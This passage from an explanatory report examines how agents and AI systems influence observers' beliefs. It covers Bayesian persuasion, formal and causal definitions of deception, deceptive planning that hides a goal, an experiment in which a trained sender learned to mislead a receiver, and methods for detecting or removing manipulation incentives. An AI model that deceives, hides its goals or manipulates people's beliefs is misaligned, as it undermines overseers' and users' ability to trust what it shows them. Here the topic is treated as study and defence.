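The supervisor may not believe the robot even if it is honest. But it can support its claim by driving north while she watches, or by sending her a picture of the cleared corridor. Telling her first also keeps her from mistaking the trip for a fault.

Speech takes time and attention. Kambhampati argues that sending the robot's whole model would take a lot of resources and, more importantly, would be too much for the human to understand. This is a good reason to keep explanations short, but often a weak reason to stay silent. Telling the supervisor about the corridor takes the robot one message, while going south requires 2 extra units of effort on every trip.

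A driver also can't explain a stray indicator to someone who is about to step off the kerb. An agreed signal is much faster than a sentence, but it works only if people trust it, and an indicator that has been flashing wrongly for half a minute has already lost some of that trust. When people can foresee the problem, they can speak before it becomes urgent, as Rob does if it mentions the salt before Hanna pours.

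The hardest objection to answer is that the speaker still decides what to say. The listener's freedom to ask questions helps only if she knows what to ask, and the supervisor has no reason to ask about a lift that she is sure is broken. The robot could add a sentence telling her that it has left out other differences and offering to list them. It could also volunteer facts that bear on the decision she is about to make, not only those that make its own plan look good. Even with both practices, the speaker would still choose what to leave out, and one who benefits from the listener's ignorance could mislead her using only true statements.

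## Choosing the belief for the agent's own ends

An agent that benefits from what others believe can start with what it wants the observer to do, work out which belief would lead her to do it, and look for evidence that would give her that belief. If she already holds a mistaken belief that serves this purpose, the agent may only have to maintain it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

One economic model of this is called Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduce it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is more than 50% likely, and she is assumed to convict at exactly 50% too. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and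 which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he finds out the whole truth every time, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with a cruder test, which comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
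|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Negative | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

Half of the people who test positive are guilty, so a positive result raises the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty to exactly 50%. She convicts 60 people, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to maximize convictions. If the test flagged any more innocent people, a positive result would leave her belief below 50% and she would acquit everyone.

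The prosecutor gains because he has to report the result truthfully. If he could announce "positive" whatever the test showed, the judge would learn nothing from the announcement. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption suits American courts, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favouring the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the rest. They also show that he would do just as well if he could withhold results, provided the judge knew which test he had run and could verify anything he reported.

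### What honest evidence cannot do

The probability of guilt is the sum, over all results, of the probability of each result times the probability of guilt given that result. The beliefs the judge might hold after the test, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must therefore average to the belief she started with. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so for any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting one, there is a test that produces it.

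If some results raise the judge's belief, others must therefore lower it. If a test leads to conviction with probability p, her belief in those cases is at least 0.5, so her average belief is at least 0.5p. That average has to equal 0.3, so p cannot be more than 0.6. In general, the maximum probability of persuading someone to act is their starting belief divided by the belief they need to act. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants.

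The same arithmetic can serve a public purpose. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) reviews a model of speed traps by Lazear (2006). Suppose 20 police officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and drivers slow down wherever they think the chance of meeting an officer is at least a third. If the officers spread out at random over the whole road, the chance is 20% everywhere and everyone speeds. If they always watch the same 20 miles, drivers slow down only there. If they spread out at random over a 60-mile stretch that drivers know about, the chance on that stretch is a third, and drivers slow down on all of it.

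These averages use the observer's own starting belief, which Kamenica and Gentzkow assume the sender shares, so their model doesn't cover an agent who knows that the observer is mistaken. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model to people who start with different beliefs. Suppose the supervisor is 80% sure that the northern corridor is blocked, and the robot offers her a sensor reading that is right 95% of the time. She sees a 23% chance that the sensor will read "clear", which would raise her belief that the corridor is clear to 83%. Otherwise it will read "blocked", which would lower that belief to 1%. On average, she expects her belief to stay at 20%. The robot knows that the corridor is clear, so it expects her belief to rise to 79% on average.

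More generally, if an observer correctly judges how reliable a test is, her belief in whatever is true will rise on average, or stay the same if the test is uninformative. This holds even for the prosecutor's test. For innocent defendants, the judge's average belief in guilt falls from 30% to 21%, although it rises to 50% for the 30 she wrongly convicts. An agent that wants to strengthen a false belief on average must therefore find an observer who misjudges what the evidence means.

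### The case for persuading an informed judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow write of the sender's "intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", apparently as a description rather than a criticism. There is a serious argument that the judge has nothing to complain about. She knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it. Kamenica points out that receivers in this model have well-calibrated beliefs, so half of the defendants the judge considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty. She is also free to ignore the test, so she can't expect to do worse with it than without it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, limited rationality may be part of the reason.

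But the judge does no better with the test either. If she acquits everyone, 70 of her 100 verdicts are correct. With the test, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, which also makes 70. Her beliefs become more accurate, with their average squared error falling from 0.21 to 0.15, but only the prosecutor benefits. The argument also leaves out the 30 innocent people who go to prison, whose interests the judge's understanding of the test does not protect.

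A judge who can commit herself in advance is in a much stronger position. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she could bind herself to acquit whenever she had any doubt, the prosecutor would have to run a fully informative investigation, because he prefers 30 convictions to none. Even a rule of convicting only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt would leave about 3 innocent people convicted instead of 30, and 97 correct verdicts instead of 70. She could also gather her own evidence. After a result that points to guilt, she is so evenly balanced between convicting and acquitting that any useful information would help her.

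Understanding the evidence therefore protects the judge from being fooled by it, but she still can't control which evidence she sees. This kind of persuasion is much easier to defend as legitimate if the receiver can insist on a better test or get one elsewhere.

### Three definitions and three verdicts

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that 39% of the 18 papers in their earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. The formal definitions that do exist differ on whether the prosecutor's conduct counts as deception.

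Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, define manipulation as deliberately using someone while making sure to conceal it. Write D_i for "agent i deliberately brings it about that", E_j φ for "j's actions lead to φ", and K_j for "j knows that". Leaving out a placeholder for other effects, one form of manipulation is:

D_i(E_j φ ∧ ¬K_j D_i E_j φ)

In words, i deliberately gets j to bring about φ and deliberately keeps j from knowing this. Leturc and Bonnet say that ordinary advertising is only influence, because buyers know that the advertiser wants them to buy. Advertising becomes manipulation if the advertiser hides the technique, as with subliminal images. Like the open advertiser, the prosecutor influences the judge without manipulating her.

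He would be manipulating her if he led her to think that a neutral laboratory had chosen the test. But as long as she knew the test's error rates, his motive would make no difference to her belief or her verdict. Concealment can still matter morally, but in this case it would not cause the conviction.

The logic can also classify open influence as coercion when there is no pressure. Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion as influence by pressure without concealment, like a robber with a gun, but their formula leaves out the pressure. It requires only that i deliberately gets j to act deliberately and to know that i is behind it. A prosecutor who made a point of telling the judge what he was trying to do would fit that formula.

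Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, define persuasion as knowingly acting so that someone believes a claim, even one they already believe. Persuasion becomes deception if the persuader believes the claim is false. In their example, a bot persuades a man with back pain that a drug isn't addictive, knowing that it is. They call this deception malevolent because the bot believes the man will suffer for believing the claim. The deception would be benevolent if the bot thought the false belief would be good for him, and it would be reckless if the bot had no idea either way.

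In this theory, the prosecutor does not deceive the judge, because beliefs are all-or-nothing and the judge never comes to believe that the defendant is guilty. She considers guilt and innocence both plausible before the test, and still does after a positive result. For the same reason, the theory can't explain why she changes her verdict. It treats acquittal and conviction as equally rational for her, whether she puts the probability of guilt at 30% or 50%. Bonnet and colleagues leave degrees of belief to future work.

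A causal definition by Ward and colleagues gives the opposite answer. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it as three conditions. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T falsely believes the claim.
3. S does not believe the claim.

The definition of beliefs and intentions is based on behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the claim was false. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

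Their example is a war game in which a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender but can't see which kind it faces. A weak defender gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for retreating. Because the attacker attacks anyone who retreats, a weak defender scores 2 by standing firm and only 1 by retreating. If the attacker were certain to hold back, the weak defender would retreat and score 3, so its reason for standing firm is to prevent the attack. When the weak defender stands firm, the attacker holds back, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and so counts as falsely believing that the defender is strong.

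Under the definition, the prosecutor deceives the judge when she convicts an innocent person. He intends the conviction, because he would accept a perfect test if conviction were certain anyway. The judge counts as believing that the defendant is guilty, because she convicts as she would if she had observed guilt, and she would have acquitted if she had observed innocence. The prosecutor does not count as believing that the defendant is guilty, because he would run the same test on someone he knew to be innocent.

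This seems too harsh, since the judge thinks guilt is no more than 50% likely. By the same standard, the students who cautiously answered "turn" when the indicator misled them would count as believing there would be a turn, however unsure they were. A definition based on behaviour is useful for machines whose beliefs nobody can inspect directly, but it can count an agent as believing something when the agent is only gambling on it.

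### Hiding a goal

Deceptive planning usually relies on the observer not knowing how the agent chose its path, whereas the judge knows how the prosecutor chose his evidence. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) gives an early general method, with the example of a delivery drone that hides its destination from possible attackers. The planner for friendly and hostile observers described earlier is a more recent, related method that can steer towards a decoy goal.

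Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows the observer's starting beliefs, what the observer thinks each movement costs, and how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. From this, the agent can work out how likely the observer will think each goal is when the agent is at any given position. It then looks for the most deceptive way to travel that still gives it the best possible chance of reaching its real goal.

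The designer can choose between two kinds of deception, exaggeration and ambiguity. For exaggeration, the penalty at each position is 1 plus the observer's belief in the real goal, minus its belief in the most likely wrong goal. For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of the differences between the observer's beliefs in every pair of goals, with each pair counted in both directions.

The observer in the earlier example is 70% sure of the wrong goal and 30% sure of the right one. The exaggeration penalty is 0.6, and falls to 0.2 if the observer becomes 90% sure of the wrong goal, so an agent trying to reduce this penalty has a reason to strengthen the mistake. The ambiguity penalty is 0.8, and falls to zero if the observer is evenly split between the goals. An agent trying to be ambiguous would therefore make this observer's belief more accurate, but only until it reached an even split.

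These methods depend on how efficiently the observer expects the agent to move. If the observer expects the agent to wander at random, the observer can't infer the agent's goal from its path, so the path cannot mislead. In Savas and colleagues' model, the agent then stops trying to deceive and takes the shortest route.

An observer who can't work out what the agent is doing may still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies players who differ in how many levels of beliefs about beliefs they can handle. A player who reasons about others' beliefs can exploit one who doesn't by acting so that the simpler player infers the wrong conclusion. The simpler player can't represent what is happening.

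Alon and colleagues give that player an alarm that goes off when the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any type of opponent the player knows about. The player then stops trusting its inferences and acts defensively, for example by quitting even though this lowers its own payoff. In a repeated game about dividing money and a game in which one player's gain was the other's loss, the alarm reduced exploitation and made the outcomes more equal. But a more sophisticated opponent could learn to stay just below the alarm's threshold, and an oversensitive alarm would often go off when there was no deception. It might also go off at a robot that was exaggerating its path without intending to deceive.

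### What each course of action aims at

The four ways of responding to a mistaken observer can lead an agent to make the same movement or say the same sentence in a given situation. They differ in the agent's goal, and so in what it will do when circumstances change.

| Course | What the agent optimises | What it must know about the observer | What happens when its interests conflict with the truth |
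|---|---|---|---|
| Acting predictably | Its task, with a penalty for surprise | What she expects it to do | It gains nothing from misleading her, but may confirm her mistake to avoid surprising her |
| Showing the truth | Her belief in its real goal, up to a limit on cost | How she infers goals from movement | It sacrifices some task performance for clarity, up to the limit |
| Telling her | A plan that she will accept, with few corrections | Which parts of her model are wrong | It says only what it believes, but may leave other mistakes alone |
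| Choosing her belief | Its own gain from what she does | What she believes, how she reads evidence, and what she will do as a result | It informs her only as far as that pays |

An agent that chooses the observer's belief needs to know the most about her, and can fail badly if it is wrong about her. Suppose the prosecutor wrongly thought the judge would convict at a 40% probability of guilt. He would choose a test that flagged all 30 guilty defendants and 45 innocent ones. A positive result would leave her 40% sure of guilt, which is too low for her to convict, so she would acquit all 100 defendants.

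An agent that chooses the belief for its own ends may still tell the whole truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for the public, ω. The lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a policy the lobbyist favours whatever the facts, and α is the weight the lobbyist gives to the public interest. The lobbyist does best to reveal everything if α is above one half and nothing if it is below.

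Suppose ω is equally likely to be 0 or 1, ω* is 2, and the lobbyist's loss is the square of the gap between the policy it wants and the one it gets. At α = 0.8, the average loss is 0.10 if the politician learns the truth and 0.25 if she doesn't. At α = 0.2, the losses are 1.60 and 1.45, so the lobbyist prefers silence. An honest study would leave the politician well informed, but she could rely on getting one only while the lobbyist's interests stayed the same. In this example a slanted study is never the lobbyist's best choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if industries benefit from funding slanted research, the reason may be that their audience isn't fully rational, that they can distort the results afterwards, or that their interests are more complicated than the lobbyist's.

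Sahbane and colleagues tested what happens when interests conflict only occasionally. In their second game, one agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to another, which bets on the number. The sender usually gains when the bet is right, but in 10% of games it gains more if the bet is wrong in a particular way. The receiver can't tell which games these are and does best to follow the signal every time. Without a safeguard, the sender learned to mislead the receiver in that 10% of games and report honestly in the rest.

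The researchers tried two remedies. When they removed the sender's influence on the receiver during training, the sender learned nothing useful, because influence was its only way to score. They point out that this training also rules out teaching and honest persuasion. When they instead checked each new policy against the three conditions for deception and rejected any that met them, the sender learned to report the number honestly every time. The check went through every possible case in a tiny one-round game, starting from a policy the researchers already knew was safe. If it started from a perfect test, the check would also reject the prosecutor's crude one.

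## Does it matter whether the agent aims at the belief?

A robot that goes south to keep the supervisor believing in the rubble is deceiving her. If it goes south only to avoid looking strange, she is still just as mistaken. People disagree about how much the robot's aim matters. On one view, a change of belief that is only a side effect cannot be manipulation, because the agent was not trying to affect the observer's mind. On the opposing view, an agent that foresees how its behaviour will affect someone's beliefs needs the same justification as if it had intended the effect.

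### Packing a suitcase

In his lectures on ethics, Kant describes a man who packs his luggage so that people will conclude he is leaving on a journey. Kant does not count this as a lie, because the man has declared nothing and the onlookers have no right to a declaration of his plans. But if the man is staying at home, he deceives them in the sense used here, because he sets out to cause a false belief.

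Suppose his neighbour is filling suitcases with old clothes for a charity shop, and knows that people in the street will think he is leaving too. Call the two men the pretender and the donor. Both pack suitcases in front of the same people, who wrongly conclude that each man is leaving.

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, treats them differently. In its standard form, it permits an act that has a good effect and a bad one if:

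1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The donor meets all four conditions, since the clothes reach the shop whatever his neighbours believe. The pretender needs people to believe that he is leaving, so their false belief is the means to his end. However, the doctrine does not excuse every by-product. If the donor knew that a woman across the road would cancel her holiday to look after his cat, donating some old clothes would hardly justify letting her do it.

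The best argument for treating the two men differently is that only the pretender has a reason to keep the false belief going. He has a reason to carry the suitcases past the window if nobody notices them, and to order a taxi if someone starts to doubt him. The donor has no reason to do either, so other people can discover the mistake he causes much more easily. The distinction also seems necessary for ordinary life. People in view of others constantly give them evidence that they may misread, and someone who had to justify each foreseeable misreading as if it were a deliberate trick could hardly go out in public.

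The best argument on the other side starts from the fact that the woman loses the same holiday whichever man she is watching. If the donor could have prevented this with one sentence, then "I was only thinking about the clothes" is a poor answer. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have argued along these lines against double effect in general. They say that someone deciding whether an act is permissible should normally consider what it will do to people rather than their own intentions. Observers also can't see an agent's aims, and an agent that profits from a mistake can easily claim that it was only going about its business.

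These arguments are partly about different questions. An agent's aims are good evidence of how it will behave when circumstances change. What it foresees affects what it owes people now, including a warning when one is easy to give. The donor can therefore be at fault for saying nothing without having manipulated anyone.

### A test for aiming

We can tell whether an agent is aiming at a belief by asking whether it would have acted the same way if the action had not changed the belief. The donor would still have packed if the whole street had been away, but the pretender would not have.

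Honest agents fail the test too. A robot that exaggerates its path to show its goal would take the straight path if the observer could learn nothing from the detour. A driver who switches the indicator from left to right does so only because of what the onlooker will think. Failing the test shows that an agent is aiming at a belief, but not that it is doing anything wrong.

The test also fails to detect aims that make no difference to behaviour. If the donor is delighted to fool his neighbours but would have packed the clothes anyway, he passes. And the question is incomplete until someone specifies what the observer would have believed instead and what else would have stayed the same.

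### Incentives in causal influence diagrams

Researchers who study the incentives of artificial agents have made the test precise with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with separate symbols for the agent's decisions, what it is trying to maximise (its utility), and everything else. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about students' test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Attendance also depends on illness, which the lecturer can't affect.

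An earlier definition of incentives covered anything the agent would change if it could. A chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. Carey and colleagues therefore define a "control incentive" by what the agent can achieve through its decision. Write s for what the agent knows when it decides, U for its utility, and X for some other variable, such as an observer's belief. The agent has a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is some possible s and some alternative decision d for which:

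E[U with X as it would be under d | s] ≠ E[U | s]

On the left side of the equation, the agent makes its best decision, but X turns out as if it had decided on d. For the pretender, X is his neighbours' belief about whether he is staying, and d is keeping the suitcases in the attic. If he packs but his neighbours still believe he is staying, he gains nothing, so the two sides differ and he has an incentive on their belief. For the donor, the two sides are equal.

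Carey and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. The lecturer can therefore have an incentive on attendance but not on illness. A path does not guarantee an incentive, because the effect may be zero in a particular case.

The verdict is also reliable only if the diagram is accurate. As *Agent Incentives* (2021) explains, if a variable affects the utility and the diagram leaves out that arrow, the analysis will miss the incentive. A company could make its product look innocent by leaving out the arrow from customers' beliefs to its revenue.

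### Removing the incentive but not the influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing an agent's incentive to influence a person's beliefs, rather than rewarding the agent only when those beliefs are true. It is often hard to specify which beliefs someone should have, and it may be unethical to try. Farquhar et al. call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and they suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

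Farquhar and colleagues' method scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part of the world developed as it would have under some default action. The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing the delicate part. They interpret such an agent as not intending to affect that part.

A commenter in an online discussion of an earlier method of this kind gives a simple example. A website suggests five posts in a row to get as many clicks as possible. A visitor clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so keen on pandas that they click on every later one. Five panda posts therefore earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the website must calculate as though the visitor's opinion of pandas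 will not change, its estimate for the panda posts is only about 0.66 clicks, so it chooses cats.

Farquhar and colleagues test such an agent in a small simulated world. The agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent scored as though the person will stay where they are gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. But it still takes the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident.

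The researchers say that this flexibility is often desirable. When applied to beliefs, it means an agent may refuse to create a mistaken belief for its own benefit but still exploit one it finds. If the supervisor already mistakenly thinks the northern corridor is blocked, and the robot gains from having it to itself, this method gives the robot no reason to correct her.

Removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Their method therefore builds in the second and third conditions of double effect, and relies on stability where the doctrine requires a good enough reason. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because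 people are already influenced from many directions, but they say stability is hard to prove.

The other experiment used an unstable world, in which simulated systems recommended articles to simulated users, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the articles were chosen at random. A system that predicts users well tends to show them the same topics repeatedly, which strengthens their existing tastes even if the system has no incentive to strengthen them.

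It is also hard to separate a belief from everything else an action changes. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents carrying an expensive mace. The new players lose, overrate the mace and buy one. To remove the system's incentive to mislead players, the designers could make it predict purchases as though players still had their original opinion of the mace. But players who face a mace also learn how to use one. The system has no data on players who gained the skill without the higher opinion, so it can predict the purchases from skill alone and will go on matching new players with mace carriers exactly as before.

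Proponents of the criticised definition agreed in a reply that an agent with no control incentive on something may still influence it as a side effect. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman's side answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose. This is a serious worry for an observer's beliefs, since most actions that change one belief change several others.

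### What the predictability planner aims at

The planner that penalises surprise passes the test within a single round of planning, because it holds the observer's prediction fixed while it compares plans. Chiva Gil and colleagues contrast it with a planner that makes its goal legible, which they ran on the same two-goal task. They write that their robot avoids surprising observations "instead of aiming to directly influence the other agents' beliefs".

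In reality, the robot's movement affects its later costs by changing the observer's belief, which changes the next forecast and therefore the cost of the next movement. The planner ignores this path because it treats the current forecast as fixed. That is close to the simplest version of Farquhar and colleagues' method, which holds the delicate part at its current value, although Chiva Gil and colleagues designed their planner for other reasons.

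The robot still influences the observer's belief, and when predictability was weighted heavily, it strengthened the observer's mistake until the robot could not reach its goal. The robot was not manipulating anyone, since this effect was a by-product, but its lack of any aim to influence the belief did not protect the observer.

### Looking one step further ahead

A planner that predicts how the observer will update has a different incentive. The following two-step version of the earlier example illustrates this, but it was written for this report and is not a result from the paper.

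After the robot's first step, let b be the probability that the observer gives to the wrong goal. The observer expects the next sideways position to be m = 2b − 1, which is +1 for someone certain of the wrong goal and −1 for someone certain of the right one. Hold the variance of the prediction, v, fixed at 1.84. The second step then costs:

(y + 1)²/2 + λ(y − m)²/(2v)

The robot can do no better than y = (λm − v)/(λ + v). Putting this back into the cost gives λ(m + 1)²/(2(λ + v)), and since m + 1 = 2b, the lowest possible cost of the second step is:

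2λb²/(λ + v)

The cost is proportional to the square of the probability on the wrong goal. It disappears if the observer becomes certain of the right goal, so a robot that counts this cost in advance gains by moving the belief. The results for λ = 1, starting from the same observer who is 70% sure of the wrong goal, are:

| Planner | First position | Belief in the true goal afterwards | Cost of first step | Cost of second step | Total |
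|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the belief as fixed | −0.51 | 0.54 | 0.345 | 0.148 | 0.493 |
| Foresees the update | −0.67 | 0.62 | 0.366 | 0.101 | 0.467 |

The robot that foresees the update accepts 0.021 more cost in the first step to save 0.047 in the second. It fails the test because it aims at the observer's belief: it would stop at −0.51 if its movement could not change that belief. But it leaves the observer better informed than the robot without this aim does.

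Foresight doesn't always lead the robot to correct the observer's mistake, though. At λ = 20, the robot that treats the belief as fixed lowers the observer's belief in the true goal from 0.30 to 0.20, and the robot that foresees the update still lowers it to 0.22. Counting more future steps would give the robot a stronger reason to correct the mistake early.

This incentive favours beliefs that predict the robot's behaviour, whether or not they are true. The second-step penalty depends only on how likely the observer thinks the wrong movement is, not on why they think so. Suppose the onlooker at the junction could expect a right turn either because the driver lives in that direction, which is true, or because the road to the left is closed, which is false. Either belief makes the right turn unsurprising and reduces the driver's penalty by the same amount. If the onlooker would accept the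 false explanation more readily, a driver who only wanted to be predictable would have a reason to encourage it.

For the same reason, the planner gains nothing by correcting a mistake that doesn't affect the forecast. For example, it would gain nothing by correcting an onlooker who rightly expects the car to turn but wrongly thinks the driver is fleeing the police.

### Side effects on what people know

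Some designers want agents to take responsibility for by-products. If a robot breaks a vase that nobody told it to avoid, the broken vase is a side effect. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend this idea in *Epistemic Side Effects* to changes in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective does not explicitly mention.

An agent can cause a false belief by saying something untrue, by acting in a way that others misread, or by changing the world without anyone noticing. If someone secretly eats the cake, another person's belief that there is cake for dessert becomes false although nothing in that person's mind has changed. An agent can also leave people ignorant, for example by moving things to places they don't know about. Even a true belief can lead to harm. If a virtual assistant tells someone that the mall is open during a pandemic, they may go there and catch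 the disease.

Klassen and colleagues add a term to a robot's reward at the end of its task to make it avoid some of these effects. The term is the total reward a person can expect to earn from then on, given the state the robot leaves the world in and what the person has seen. In the experiments, this term counts about four times as much as the robot's own reward.

The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, then a person who did not see this comes in. The robot doesn't know whether the person will want utensils or dishes. The researchers compared the considerate robot with one that planned only for its own task and one that planned as though the person could see everything. The entries below are the extra costs to the person.

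| Situation | Considerate robot | Robot that cares only about its task | Robot that assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Person wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person wants the dishes but checks only one cupboard | 0 | Never finishes | 0 |
| Floor is wet and a sign warns of it | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

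In the first three situations, the considerate robot lost 4 points for the extra time it took to put everything back where the person expected it. The robot that pursued only its task left everything in the nearest cupboard. In the fourth, the considerate robot lost 2 points by going around the warning sign. The others walked over the sign and knocked it down, so the person thought the floor was dry and slipped.

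In the wet-floor case, the robot that aims at the person's belief is the safer one, contrary to the usual suspicion of such agents. The considerate robot would have taken the shorter route if knocking over the sign had no effect on what the person believed, so it fails the test and counts as aiming at the belief. The robot that cares only about its task passes the test, but its indifference gets the person hurt. An agent can cause harmful misreadings without any motive to do so, so removing the motive is not much of a safeguard against them.

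The experiments show only that the method can work when the robot has good information. The researchers wrote the possible human behaviours by hand and gave the robot the corresponding values. A real robot would have to learn how people act on their beliefs, which the researchers describe as an important challenge. They also note that real people forget things, hold conflicting beliefs and fail to draw obvious conclusions.

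The expired food raises a different problem. The person would have seen that there was food in the cupboard, but not that it had expired. The considerate robot closed the door, which prevented illness by keeping the person from learning that the food was there. Throwing the food away or saying that it had expired would have been more open. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not penalise false beliefs directly and counts them only if they lower the person's expected reward. A robot with this objective could therefore lie whenever it calculated that the person would be better off believing the lie.

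Penalising every change in belief would not solve this, because people ought to change their minds when the world changes. Penalising false beliefs directly would discourage helpful lies, but the robot would then need an explicit model of what people believe, and someone would have to decide which exceptions to allow. The researchers' example of a possible exception is parents telling their children about the tooth fairy.

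The designer also has to decide whether the robot should correct mistakes that it did not cause. Klassen and colleagues suggest an optional cap, under which the robot gets no extra reward for leaving the person better off than they were at the start. The cap keeps the robot from meddling, but it also means that if the person was already wrong about where the dishes were when they walked into the kitchen, the robot would have no reason to correct that belief.

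## Can influence toward the truth still be manipulation?

A driver who moves out early to show that the car will turn right is trying to influence what an onlooker believes, and the belief is true. That doesn't settle whether the driver is manipulating the onlooker, because a catchy tune, a scare or a carefully chosen omission can also leave someone with a true belief. Philosophers disagree about whether a bad method can make influence wrong when the resulting belief is true.

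The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups: influence that bypasses a person's reason, trickery, and pressure. Pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, often changes what people do without changing their factual beliefs, so the other two matter more when the aim is to correct a belief.

### Leading someone astray

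In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) holds that an agent acts manipulatively if it tries to make someone fall further short of any of several ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Under these ideals, people should hold true beliefs and attend to those relevant to their situation. Their desires should fit what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

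On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on its direction, not the technique. Describing starving children in vivid detail to make someone sad is moral persuasion if the speaker thinks the sadness is appropriate. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement is providing therapy. Noggle calls this kind of influence "non-rational counselling". The same techniques would be manipulative if someone used them to push the person the other way.

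Someone can fail this test while saying only true things, because a true statement can draw attention away from what matters. In one of Noggle's examples, a chemist and a rival are competing for a woman's affection. It annoys her when the chemist broods over his work at dinner, so the rival mentions a real new finding in chemistry to get him brooding. The chemist learns something true and may be grateful, but the rival has manipulated him. Deliberately leaving out relevant information is also manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention that most of each donation pays for its overheads.

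Noggle judges an attempt to influence someone by what the influencer thinks is ideal for that person, just as we judge whether someone is lying by what they believe. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that this test misses some manipulators. A racist school principal may try to frighten a student from an oppressed group because he sincerely thinks fear is the right feeling for her. Werner also imagines Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state when serving his interests. On Noggle's account, Egon could never manipulate anyone for his own benefit. Noggle accepts a milder version of this result. He says children who sulk because they really think they deserve more attention are not acting manipulatively, although they may be selfish.

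Werner's objection is weaker when the belief is about a fact, such as which way a car will turn, because an influencer's preference for a left turn doesn't make it ideal to believe the car will turn left. The objection is stronger when someone has to decide which facts are relevant. An agent that sincerely thought only its own convenience mattered could leave out nearly everything and still not count as manipulative under the standard Werner objects to.

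### Bypassed reason and hidden influence

Other accounts define manipulation by its method. A subliminal message that made someone buy a drink without thinking would bypass their reason, and most people would call it manipulation. But few real cases are so extreme. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, guilt trips and exaggerated sales talk work through a person's deliberation. If we widen the definition to cover any non-rational influence, it also includes dressing up for a job interview, since one smart outfit is little evidence of what a person is like every day.

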